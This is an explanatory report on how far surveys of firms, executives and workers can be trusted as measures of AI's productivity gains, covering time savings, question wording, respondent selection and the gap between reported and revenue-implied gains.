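# How Reliable Is What Organizations Report About AI Productivity Gains?

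## What counts as a productivity gain, and how company reports reach forecasts

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that produces text, images or computer code in response to written requests. Economists have been trying to measure its effect on productivity since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but official statistics have been of little help. American output per hour has risen above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but a few industries account for most of the rise, and *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that AI adoption explains little of it. Researchers, central banks and investors have therefore turned to surveys. Business owners tell statistical agencies whether they use AI, executives tell central banks what it has done for their firms, and workers tell pollsters how many hours it saves them. Forecasters use some of these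 answers to estimate growth. The reliability of their estimates depends partly on whether the answers are true and whether they concern productivity at all.

### Time saved and output per hour

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Economists calculate it by subtracting the growth of hours and of capital, each weighted by its share of costs, from the growth of output. A time saving is the reduction in hours that a worker says, or a researcher shows, the same work requires. Worker surveys mostly record time savings, but forecasters want productivity gains, and a time saving becomes a productivity gain only if output per paid hour rises.

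Workers can save time without raising labour productivity. Suppose ten clerks in an insurer's claims office each work 40 paid hours a week and together settle 400 claims, or one claim per paid hour. The insurer buys an AI tool that drafts letters, and each clerk can now do the same work in 38 hours. All ten truthfully report a time saving of 5%. If they spend the two spare hours on longer breaks or waiting for new claims, the office still settles 400 claims in 400 paid hours, and its labour productivity is unchanged. Labour productivity rises by 5.3% if the clerks settle more claims (about 421 in the same hours) or if the insurer pays for fewer hours (380 for the same 400 claims).

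Calculating TFP growth also requires subtracting the contribution of added capital. Suppose the clerks settle 421 claims, but the tool and its computers add 6% to the office's capital, and capital makes up 40% of costs. The extra capital accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3% gain, so TFP grows by 2.9%. If the clerks had instead taken the two hours as slack, TFP would have fallen by 2.4%, because the insurer would be using more capital to settle the same number of claims.

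*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) describes something like the slack version in South Korea. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers there in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank. Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. Suh and Oh also asked workers to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100, which most surveys don't do. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or effectively zero. They conclude that workers take most of the saving as leisure on the job.

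That conclusion may be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Both measures are workers' own estimates, and careless estimates push any correlation towards zero. More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen, which is strange enough to raise doubts about how people understood the question. The survey does show that a worker's reported time saving is a poor guide to the same worker's reported output.

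### Who answers, and what a wrong answer costs

The evidence on AI's effects inside organizations comes from people in quite different positions.

| Evidence | Who answers | What a wrong answer costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Official business surveys | An owner, manager or bookkeeper, replying for the firm to a statistical agency | Next to nothing; the agency publishes totals, not individual replies |
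| Central-bank panels of executives | Chief executives and finance chiefs | Next to nothing, for the same reason |
| Worker surveys | Employees, often members of commercial online panels | Nothing, and a hasty answer saves time |
| Consultancy and business-group polls | Executives or staff whom the sponsor recruits | Nothing, though the sponsor may prefer one result |
| Earnings calls | Executives of listed companies, speaking to investors on the record | Possible lawsuits over a false statement of fact; much less over a hopeful forecast |
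| Internal usage counts | Nobody; software records log-ins, prompts or accepted suggestions | A low count can hurt an employee whose manager watches the figures |

A bookkeeper filling in a government survey has no reason to lie about AI, but also no reason to spend hours checking the answers. The main American example of an official business survey is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which put adoption at under 19% of establishments in figures that Fortune (2026) reported in April. Respondents can more easily say whether their firm uses AI than what it has gained from it. In the survey of almost 6,000 executives across four countries reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity so far, while forecasting a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

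Workers answer more readily. About 55% of American workers use AI on the job, and roughly a third of those say it saves them one to two hours on their assignments, according to Census Bureau data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026).

The threat of a lawsuit discourages executives from making false claims on earnings calls, where they present quarterly results to investors, but it applies to only a small share of what they say about AI. US securities law protects forecasts that carry suitable warnings, though not false statements about the past, and executives mostly talk about AI's future gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed firms, in which every sentence about productivity was classified by topic, tense and direction using a language model. Around 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI concerned future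 gains, compared with about three-quarters of the others. 95% of the AI sentences described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others. The tense alone does not show that executives were being evasive, because a young technology would attract talk about the future anyway.

Internal usage counts don't depend on anyone answering truthfully, but they measure activity rather than output. An insurer's staff could send a thousand prompts without settling any more claims. It is also hard to tell from these records what kind of activity the AI was used for. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared their worker survey with measures that AI providers build from chat logs, and found that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations.

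### From a survey answer to a national estimate

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have the best-documented method for turning workers' answers into a figure for the whole economy. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64, and first asked about time savings in November 2024.

In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), respondents who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week stated how many hours they had worked. They then estimated how many additional hours the same work would have taken without the tools, choosing from a set of ranges. Of these users, 33.0% chose an hour or less and 20.5% chose four hours or more. Each user's saved hours as a share of hours worked averaged 5.4%, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

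Most workers were not users, and non-users count as zero. Spreading the savings over everyone's hours brings the figure down to 1.4%. (The two averages imply that users worked about 26% of all hours, somewhat above the 21.8% of workers who had used the tools that week.)

The remaining steps turn hours into output. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), start from a standard production function, Y = AK^α L^(1−α), in which output Y depends on capital K, labour L and a TFP term A. They suppose that every worker puts the saved time into additional production. Holding A and K fixed, they get

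ΔY/Y ≈ (1 − α) × Σ(wᵢsᵢ) / Σ(wᵢℓᵢ)

where wᵢ is worker i's hourly wage, sᵢ the hours saved, ℓᵢ the hours worked and 1 − α labour's share of production costs. The wages are there because the model treats pay as a measure of what an hour of work adds to output, so an hour that a lawyer saves counts for more than an hour that a receptionist saves. Better-paid workers use AI more, and the weighted saving comes out at 2.1%. The labour share, 0.57, is there because effective hours grow while machines and buildings do not, and output therefore grows less than in proportion. Multiplying 2.1% by 0.57 gives 1.2%. An earlier version of the calculation, before the economists corrected a fault in their questionnaire, gave 1.1%, and that is the figure most people quote.

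The model treats the gain as extra labour and holds TFP constant. But national statisticians count paid hours, which have not changed, so the same 1.2% would appear in the official accounts as higher labour productivity and, with capital fixed, as higher TFP.

Later waves show larger savings. The quarterly series in Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, rises from 1.41% of all work hours at the end of 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. In the newest wave, from August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows 40.5% of workers using generative AI for their jobs, 5.3% of work hours spent using it, and 2.1% of hours saved. The table applies the remaining steps to that wave, first with the reported saving and then with half of it.

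| | November 2024 | August 2026 | August 2026, saving halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.05% |
| After weighting by wages | 2.1% | about 3.0% | about 1.5% |
| After multiplying by the labour share (0.57) | 1.2% | about 1.7% | about 0.9% |

The wage-weighted entries for 2026 are approximations, because they assume that wages raise the saving by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, as in 2024. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* gives late-2025 figures from the St. Louis Fed that fit that range, with 1.6% of hours saved and a productivity gain of 1.3%. Without wage weighting, the figure for August 2026 would be 1.2%, or 0.6% with the saving halved.

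Every step after the survey question is a multiplication, so any error in the answers carries through proportionally to the national estimate. If workers report twice the time they really save, the estimate is twice as high as it should be. The 1.7% result is the total rise in the level of output since the tools appeared in late 2022, not an annual growth rate. Spread over nearly four years, it is a little under half a percentage point a year, or less than a quarter of a point if the time saved is halved. For comparison, American labour productivity outside farming grew by 2.3% in 2024.

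Bick and his co-authors check their figure against randomized experiments. Workers spent a wage-weighted 7.0% of their hours using AI in late 2024. Dividing the 2.1% time saving by that share implies that workers were about 30% more productive while using AI, close to the 27% average gain in experiments on particular tasks. The match is encouraging, but it is a limited check because workers reported both the time they spent using AI and the time it saved them. If they had reported double the true amount for both, the ratio would still be 30%, but the national estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

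AI use and reported time savings also do not always move together. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 45.2% of workers used the tools, 6.3% of hours were spent on them and 2.2% of hours were saved. By August, the share of users had dropped by almost five points and the hours of use by a sixth, but the reported saving had hardly changed. The remaining users may have been getting more out of each hour, or the difference may have been noise between two survey waves.

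The estimate depends as much on the assumption that workers use saved time for more work as it does on their survey answers. In an interview for the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), Bick treats the estimate as a potential gain. It is too high if workers ease up instead of taking on the next task, and too low if firms automate a job entirely, because no worker remains in that job to report a saving.

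### Official figures and forecasts that use the answers

The Bank of Korea's estimate rests entirely on workers' survey answers. In August 2025, the bank converted the 3.8% time saving among Korean users into a potential productivity gain of at most 1.0%, according to Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*. Herald Business' *Bank of Korea report* says the bank returned to the same survey in June 2026 and explained that the gain of about 1% would follow if workers turned all the saved time into output, and that this was not happening. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) observes that some estimates assume all saved time goes to productive use.

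Private forecasters mix their sources. In its March 2026 AI adoption tracker, the investment bank Goldman Sachs set the Census Bureau's adoption rate, which comes from firms, beside workers' reports of saving up to an hour a day. Consultancy polls also reach policymakers. A San Francisco Fed letter (2026) cites a McKinsey survey alongside the work of Bick, Blandin and Deming on how readily people and businesses adopted the tools.

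The forecast with the most money at stake has a less clear link to the surveys. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the forecasts that the US Congress uses for its budget. CBO (2026) expects the adoption of generative AI to support economic growth in 2027 and 2028. On their page for the adoption paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) list the CBO among the policy bodies that have used their survey, along with a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, but this does not show that the CBO took its productivity figure from workers' answers. According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, the CBO's February 2026 baseline was the first to include a productivity adjustment for AI, and federal borrowing could be roughly $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent rise in labour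 productivity proved temporary.

### What goes into a reported gain

A reported gain is the productivity increase that respondents attribute to AI when someone asks them for it directly. (It can differ from the gain implied by a firm's own figures for revenue and employment.) Several things can separate it from the truth:

reported gain = true gain + misperception + shading + random error

Misperception is an honest error about one's own gain. For example, a clerk might remember the letter that AI drafted in seconds and forget the twenty minutes she spent correcting another. Shading means bending an answer to win approval or gain an advantage. When people shade for approval, called social desirability bias, they shift their answers towards what they think others would approve of or what fits their self-image. Strategic misreporting happens when money, status or a job depends on the answer,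 as it may for a manager who has to defend the AI budget. Random error is any other error, such as rounding or an unusual week, and it averages out to zero across many people.

Misperception and shading can each make a reported gain smaller than the real one. For example, an employee who suspects that colleagues look down on AI users has a reason to report less than she gained. The two can also offset each other, so an accurate average does not prove that people answered accurately.

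The sum excludes respondent selection because selection doesn't make any individual answer wrong. If people who like AI are more likely to join online panels or open an email about AI, a survey can give the wrong figure for the country even when every reply is truthful.

A larger sample reduces only random error. Suppose the true average gain is 3%, misperception adds one percentage point and shading adds another, and individual answers have a standard deviation of ten points. Random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.4% to 5.6% with 1,000 respondents and from about 4.9% to 5.1% with 100,000. Both intervals are centered on 5%, two points above the true gain.

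Until August 2025, Bick and his co-authors asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked about use only if they said yes. That month they randomly gave some respondents the question about use first. Among people who got the original order, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% of those who got the new order. Bick and his co-authors suspect that some people had denied knowing about it because they guessed that a "no" would spare them further questions. Correcting for this raised the reported rates of use in 2024 by five to six percentage points. Each main wave that year had more than 5,000 responses, but a larger sample would not have fixed the error.

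In South Korea, a poll of 3,000 wage workers by the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business lobby, found that generative AI saved an average of 8.4 hours a week (*Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average*). The Bank of Korea's figure for users is about 1.5 hours. With samples of that size, chance cannot explain a more than fivefold difference, so it must come from the questions, the answers or the choice of respondents.

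A large sample can also suffer from selection bias. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 people, including 20,275 workers, in the summer of 2026, using a non-random online sample weighted to match the country by age, education and other characteristics. Nine percent of the workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If such workers were a third less common in the country than in the sample, the national total would be roughly a sixth lower. Weighting by age or education would not reveal the error unless those characteristics were correlated with enthusiasm for AI.

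Trends are more reliable than levels if workers overstate their savings by the same proportion in every wave. The rise from 1.41% to 2.17% of work hours would then be right in relative terms, even though both figures would be too high. But that proportion could change when an employer starts ordering staff to use AI, because the order gives them a new reason to say that it helps.

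## Why surveys of firms disagree about AI use

The consultancy McKinsey estimated that 88% of organizations used AI in 2025. The Census Bureau estimated that about 9% of American businesses did in early 2024. Yotzov and colleagues compared these estimates in the first version of their paper to show how much survey design matters. The estimates are almost tenfold apart, but they could differ this much even if no one lied.

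Suppose a marketing assistant at a furniture maker with 60 staff writes product descriptions with ChatGPT. If the Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI "in producing goods or services", the bookkeeper can truthfully answer no. If McKinsey asks the managing director whether the organization uses AI in at least one business function, he can truthfully answer yes. If the bookkeeper doesn't know the assistant uses ChatGPT, she would honestly answer no to McKinsey's question too.

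### The wording of the question

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks. At the start 3.7% said yes, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and by late 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the Bureau changed "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions" and kept the rest of the question. The figure rose to 17% because the new question also covered marketing, administration and finance.

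Europe's main survey, which the EU's statistical office Eurostat coordinates across 32 countries, gives firms a list of eight technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and machine learning. It asks whether they use any of them for any business purpose, and what they use AI for. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organizing business processes, and only about 21% in production. The share of European firms using AI for any purpose is therefore about five times the share using it for production.

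The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European ratio of AI use for any purpose to AI use in production to the United States. By that ratio, the 7% of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34% used it for any purpose, and the 10% in October would imply about 45%. In response to the new Census question, 17% of firms reported using AI. The economists suspect that the European survey's list of technologies explains much of the remaining difference, since "speech recognition" may remind a respondent of a tool that "AI" did not. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, makes little difference.

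The European ratio may also not carry over to American firms. The European survey lists marketing and accounting separately from production, so firms have reason to read "production" narrowly. An American advertising agency with only one question might well have counted its marketing work as producing a service. The old American question would then have missed less AI use than the European figures suggest. The one direct test, the change of wording in November 2025, supports a factor of about 1.7 rather than five.

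The American figure has kept rising under the broader question, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The next figures may not be comparable. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Bureau explains in the question that the term used to be AI, so the new name may have little effect on the answers. The new examples could matter more, because they are mostly uses, such as marketing, coding and pricing, while the old ones were mostly techniques, such as natural language processing. If the examples remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, the reported rate could rise without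 any firm changing what it does.

### The respondent and the sample

The person who fills in the Census form is typically not an executive and may not know what other departments do with AI, which would lower the figure. Yotzov and colleagues have a different concern about McKinsey's 88%, which they say came from a paid internet survey. They cite research that found impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid surveys aimed at a narrow group such as executives. It is hard to know whether impostors would raise or lower the figure, since they have no firm to describe. The central banks avoid the problem by recruiting executives by telephone and paying them nothing. Another survey of senior people, featured by the Japanese research institute RIETI, covered 734 American finance executives.

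The choice of firms matters because large firms use AI more. In the October 2026 Census data that Willison charted, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms used AI less than large firms in every European country it examined. A survey mostly describes small businesses if it counts each business once instead of weighting businesses by employment to reflect where most people work.

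McKinsey reports its survey results as percentages of respondents, so they depend on how many respondents work for large companies. In its 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents (software that carries out tasks in several steps), compared with 22% of those from smaller organizations (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

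The Census Bureau's 9% already gives more weight to firms with more employees, and the unweighted share of businesses was 5.4%. For the broader question, The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* gives both the weighted and unweighted shares from a Census working paper.

| Survey | Period | What counts as use | How firms count | Share using AI |
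|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | February 2024 | Producing goods or services | Each firm once | 5.4% |
| Census Bureau | February 2024 | Producing goods or services | By employment | about 9% |
| Census Bureau | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Any business function | Each firm once | 18% |
| Census Bureau | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Any business function | By employment | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US panel | November 2025 | Any technology on a list | By employment | 78% |
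| McKinsey (worldwide) | 2025 | At least one business function | Share of respondents | 88% |

Growth in AI use explains part of the gap between 9% and 88%. Under the old wording, the share of American businesses using AI nearly doubled between February 2024 and October 2025. The new wording then raised the share by a factor of about 1.7. Growth and the change in wording together account for a factor of a little over three, which leaves a factor of about three for everything else.

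The American executive panel's 78% and the Census Bureau's 32% come from the same country and about the same months, and both give more weight to larger employers. The difference between them probably comes from the list of technologies, the seniority of the respondents and the kind of firm that joins a panel, but these figures can't separate the three. The Census Bureau could measure the effect of the list by showing it to a random half of its sample. A World Bank survey from 2025–26 falls in between, with 42.7% of American firms using AI, according to Brent Orrell's newsletter *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (2026).

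The same differences help explain why worker surveys found 35% to 40% of Americans using AI on the job when the Census Bureau found only 5% to 7% of firms using it. The St. Louis Fed economists call this gap mostly illusory, which probably goes too far. If every firm with at least one AI user answered yes, the share of people working at AI-using firms would be at least as high as the share of people using AI. It should be considerably higher, because Bick and colleagues find that in most occupations fewer than half of workers have adopted generative AI.

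If half the staff at AI-using firms use the tools, the Census Bureau's 32% would imply that 16% of workers use AI, which is far too low, while the executives' 78% would imply 39%. The match is rough because the executives' list also includes robotics and other machine learning. But it suggests that many Census respondents still don't know about, or don't count, their colleagues' individual use of AI. Some of those colleagues may be hiding it.

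### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to four panels of executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University each run the panel for their own country. Chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers make up about 70% of respondents in the American panel and about 90% in the British and Australian ones. The researchers also put the questions about AI's effects to about 3,000 American workers.

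Executives chose from five answers about AI's effect on sales per employee (the paper's measure of productivity) and from five about its effect on headcount. The answers ran from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%, with "no impact" in the middle.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All firms | US employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% | |
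| No effect on productivity, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% | |
| No effect on employment, past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% | |
| Average effect on productivity, past three years | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% | +0.49% |
| Average effect on employment, past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% | +0.33% |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% | +0.92% |
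| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% | +0.45% |

These figures come from the March 2026 revision. The first version's abstract gave the share of firms reporting no effect on either productivity or employment as "over 80%", but its text already gave the higher shares for each outcome separately. Both sets of figures can be true, since a firm that reports no effect on one outcome may report an effect on the other.

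The averages are imprecise because the researchers counted every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5% and every smaller effect as 2.5%. About 12% of firms expect a productivity gain of more than 5%, and they account for 0.9 percentage points of the 1.44% forecast for all firms. If they actually expect gains of 15%, the overall forecast would be about 2.3%.

The paper's abstract compares the executives' forecast of a 0.7% fall in employment with the employees' forecast of a 0.5% rise. But the employees are all American, and American executives expect a 1.2% fall, so the gap between American executives and employees is wider, at about 1.6 points. Executives are better placed to forecast employment because they decide how many people to hire, and their forecast is partly a plan. Employees may also not foresee the cuts. British executives who expected AI to reduce their headcount said about two-thirds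 of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which existing staff would notice less than layoffs.

### What the zeros show

Most firms that use AI report no effect on productivity. Even if all of the 31% of firms that don't use AI answered "no impact," 58% of all firms would still be AI users that report no effect, or about 84% of users. Few executives would report no effect if they exaggerated AI's benefits whenever someone asked. By contrast, the St. Louis Fed found that nearly all the sentences linking AI to productivity on earnings calls described productivity as rising. Those sentences mostly concern the future and come from listed companies, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the setting affects what executives say.

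The zeros may not measure AI's true effect. An executive who has never tried to measure it may choose "no impact" because nothing obvious has changed. *SA firms are all-in on AI, but most can't prove it pays* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes a South African poll in which 93% of large organizations used generative AI but only 27% could measure its value. Executives could also miss a small gain amid ordinary fluctuations in sales. If the AI-using firms that reported zero had each gained 1% without noticing, the average gain across all firms would be about 0.9%, three times the reported figure.

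Yotzov and colleagues show that their panels are reliable in other respects. For example, British firms' answers about sales and employment closely match their company accounts. But a finance chief who can look up total sales in the accounts still has to estimate how much of them AI caused.

Not knowing can't fully explain why executives answer "no impact" on productivity. They know even less about the next three years, yet the share giving that answer falls from 89% to 60% when they are asked about the future. They are willing to guess when they expect something to happen. They also don't seem to be hiding job losses, since the American and British executives openly predict them. Outside evidence also points to a small effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues), finds that most firms use AI lightly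 or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity growth appears small.

Even if many of the zeros do mean "don't know", they are still evidence against the idea that respondents habitually exaggerate AI's benefits. A respondent who wanted to make AI look good, and had no figures to the contrary, would have reported a gain.

### Whether the forecasts are too hopeful

Executives expect AI to add five times as much to productivity over the next three years as they say it added over the last three. They expect the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so almost all of the increase would have to come from better tools or heavier use. That is plausible for a technology improving this quickly, but nobody can check the forecast yet, which makes any optimism in it especially hard to detect.

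General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the answers well. American executives report a smaller past gain than American employees do (0.24% against 0.49%) but predict a much larger future one (2.25% against 0.92%). If executives were simply more enthusiastic about AI, they should have given higher figures for both periods. Any optimism they have is about the future. The Atlanta Fed (2026) also found that professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, 74% more than in 2025. This spending shows that executives believe their forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

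Yotzov and colleagues argue that the panels' record is a reason for confidence. They compared executives' forecasts of sales and employment with what happened a year later, and found a clear relationship, with a slope of about 0.5. If one firm predicted sales growth ten percentage points higher than another, its growth turned out about five points higher on average. Executives evidently know something about their firms' prospects, but the most optimistic tend to predict too much growth. The slope doesn't show that the average forecast is too high, because cautious firms may do better than they predicted. The evidence also comes from one-year forecasts of sales and employment, which executives make regularly, whereas AI's effect over three years is much less familiar to them.

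The forecasts do not look too high in the first follow-up. According to Orrell, by October 2026 a further revision of the paper put AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.2 percentage points a year over the past three years and its expected contribution at 0.6 points a year over the next three. The total is about 0.6% for the past, twice the figure in the March version, and about 1.8% for the future. If the two versions are comparable, the reported gain is growing at least as fast as executives predicted. But the versions may not be comparable, because the researchers had planned to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea to the next round of the survey. The past gain is also the executives' own estimate, so an executive who has come to believe in AI could raise both numbers even if the firm produced nothing more.

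## Reported gains against gains implied by revenue and headcount

Researchers can check an executive's estimate of AI's effect on productivity against the same executive's estimates of its effects on revenue and employment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 734 American finance executives surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. Most came from The CFO Survey, a panel run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their revenue and employment estimates imply a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026 they expected a gain of 3.0%, while their revenue and employment estimates imply 1.8%.

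Output per worker grows by roughly the growth of output minus the growth of employment. Baslandze and her co-authors use revenue as the measure of output:

implied gain = AI-attributed revenue growth − AI-attributed employment growth

Suppose the finance chief of the 60-person furniture maker says that AI raised revenue by 3% and left headcount unchanged. The implied gain in output per worker is 3%. If she says AI also reduced headcount by 3%, the implied gain is 3% − (−3%), or 6%. If, when asked directly, she says AI raised output per worker by 7.5%, her reported gain exceeds the implied one by 4.5 points in the first case and 1.5 points in the second.

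The implied gain is as subjective as the reported one, because the finance chief still has to judge how much of the revenue growth came from AI. The 1.2-point gap therefore shows that the executives' answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The true gain could be above 1.8% or below 0.6%.

About 45% of recently active panel members answered the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. That could make both averages unrepresentative, but it can't explain the gap between them, because the same people supplied both.

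### How the answers became percentages

According to the *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026), the researchers asked the executives how their firm's use of AI had affected a list of outcomes over the past 12 months, and how they expected it to affect those outcomes over the next 12. The executives chose from ranges instead of giving exact figures. The researchers counted a rise of 1 to 5% as 3%, a rise of 5.1 to 10% as 7.5%, and any larger rise as 15%. They treated falls the same way and counted "little to no change" as zero.

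These ranges can exaggerate the gap at a single firm. If output per worker rose by 5.5% and revenue by 4.9%, with no change in headcount, the true gap is 0.6 points, but the coded gap is 4.5 points. Many such errors cancel out across firms. Rounding small revenue gains to zero may not, since a gain of 0.9% would count as "little to no change". At most half the executives reported a productivity gain for 2025, so this rounding could account for at most about half a point of the 1.2-point gap.

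Baslandze and colleagues also recalculated the gains using the bottom of each range and then the top. Reported gains exceeded implied ones both times, even though using the bottom should shrink the gap by counting an answer of 1 to 5% as 1%. They also repeated the comparison separately for large firms, small firms, and firms that had invested in AI, since the question also went to firms that had not.

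The researchers left out answers of "unsure" or "not applicable", but only about 5% of executives gave no usable answer about output per worker in 2025. Counting them all as zeros would lower the reported gain from 1.8% to 1.7%. Finance chiefs rarely said they were unsure, though they had the option, and their median answer for 2025 was still zero. This is some evidence that the zeros in the four-country executive survey didn't mean "don't know", although some finance chiefs may have been reluctant to admit that they didn't know.

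| | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | 1.67% | 2.10% | 2.97% | 3.06% |
| AI's effect on revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| AI's effect on employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied gain | about 0.55% | about 1.05% | 1.62% | 2.41% |

Large firms are those with at least 500 employees. The 2025 implied gains come from subtracting the averages in the table. The 2026 ones come from the paper and differ slightly from what subtraction would give, probably because some executives answered only the revenue question or only the employment question. The figures 1.62% and 2.41% are labeled medians in the paper, but they must be means, because together they average out to the overall mean of 1.8%. The median implied gain for 2026 was zero, although at least half the executives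 expected AI to raise output per worker that year.

### Why the two figures might differ

Baslandze and her co-authors think the main reason is delay. They draw on the productivity J-curve, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train staff and reorganize work before it sees the full benefit. This effort is an investment, but most of it doesn't count as output in the statistics, so measured productivity at first understates what the firm is producing. Later, the investment leads to output that does count, and measured productivity rises.

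Suppose one of the insurer's ten clerks spends a year testing the AI tool and training the others. The remaining nine each settle 42 claims a week instead of 40. The office settles 378 claims a week instead of 400, so its measured productivity falls by 5.5% even though the clerks handling claims are 5% faster. When the tenth clerk returns to claims, the office settles 420 a week, 5% more than before the tool. A graph of productivity over time dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

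The J-curve could explain a gap of 1.2 points if every worker spent only 1.2% of a 40-hour week, or about half an hour, learning and experimenting. The median firm planned to spend only a few hundred dollars per employee on AI in 2026, but that budget would mostly exclude staff time spent on experiments.

Revenue can also arrive late because products take time to sell. In the Richmond Fed's *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), John Graham, a Duke finance professor and co-author, gave the example of a company that might train its staff in the first half of 2026, produce more in the second half and not sell the extra output until 2027. This explanation fits a furniture maker, which can store unsold goods, better than an insurer, which has no such inventory. Yet the gap between reported and implied gains appears in all the major industries, according to the researchers' summary, *How Might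 AI Change the Workplace* (2026).

Revenue also misses some improvements. The insurer might write clearer letters but be unable to charge higher premiums for them. Or the furniture maker might produce 3% more tables per worker but cut prices by 2% to sell them, so revenue per worker rises by only about 1%. National statisticians adjust for prices and would count the full 3%. A reported gain of 3% would then be right, even though revenue per worker implies a smaller one.

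Executives may also be thinking of something other than output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that they count better workflows, faster tasks and greater capacity as productivity. The four-country survey, which asked about sales per employee, provides some support for this. Only 9% of its American executives reported any effect on productivity over three years, whereas at least a quarter of the finance executives reported a gain in "output per worker" in 2025 alone. The two surveys ran at about the same time but used different samples, so the wording may not explain all of the difference.

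The remaining possibility is that the executives overstated the gain, deliberately or not. Baslandze and her co-authors list optimism among the limitations of their data. The order of the questions may have encouraged it. Executives whose firms had invested in AI rated their reasons for investing, including "improving labor productivity", before they were asked whether labour productivity had risen. Those who had just called this an important reason may have been reluctant to report no gain. The forecasts are also very high. Graham pointed out that productivity doesn't normally grow by 3% a year from all causes combined, let alone from one.

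### Does the evidence favour delay?

The researchers' most specific evidence for delay is that reported gains for 2025 closely match implied gains for 2026 in all four broad sectors they compare. We would expect this match if revenue arrives a year late. But the 2026 figures are forecasts that the same executives made in the same questionnaire, so they don't show that any late revenue has arrived.

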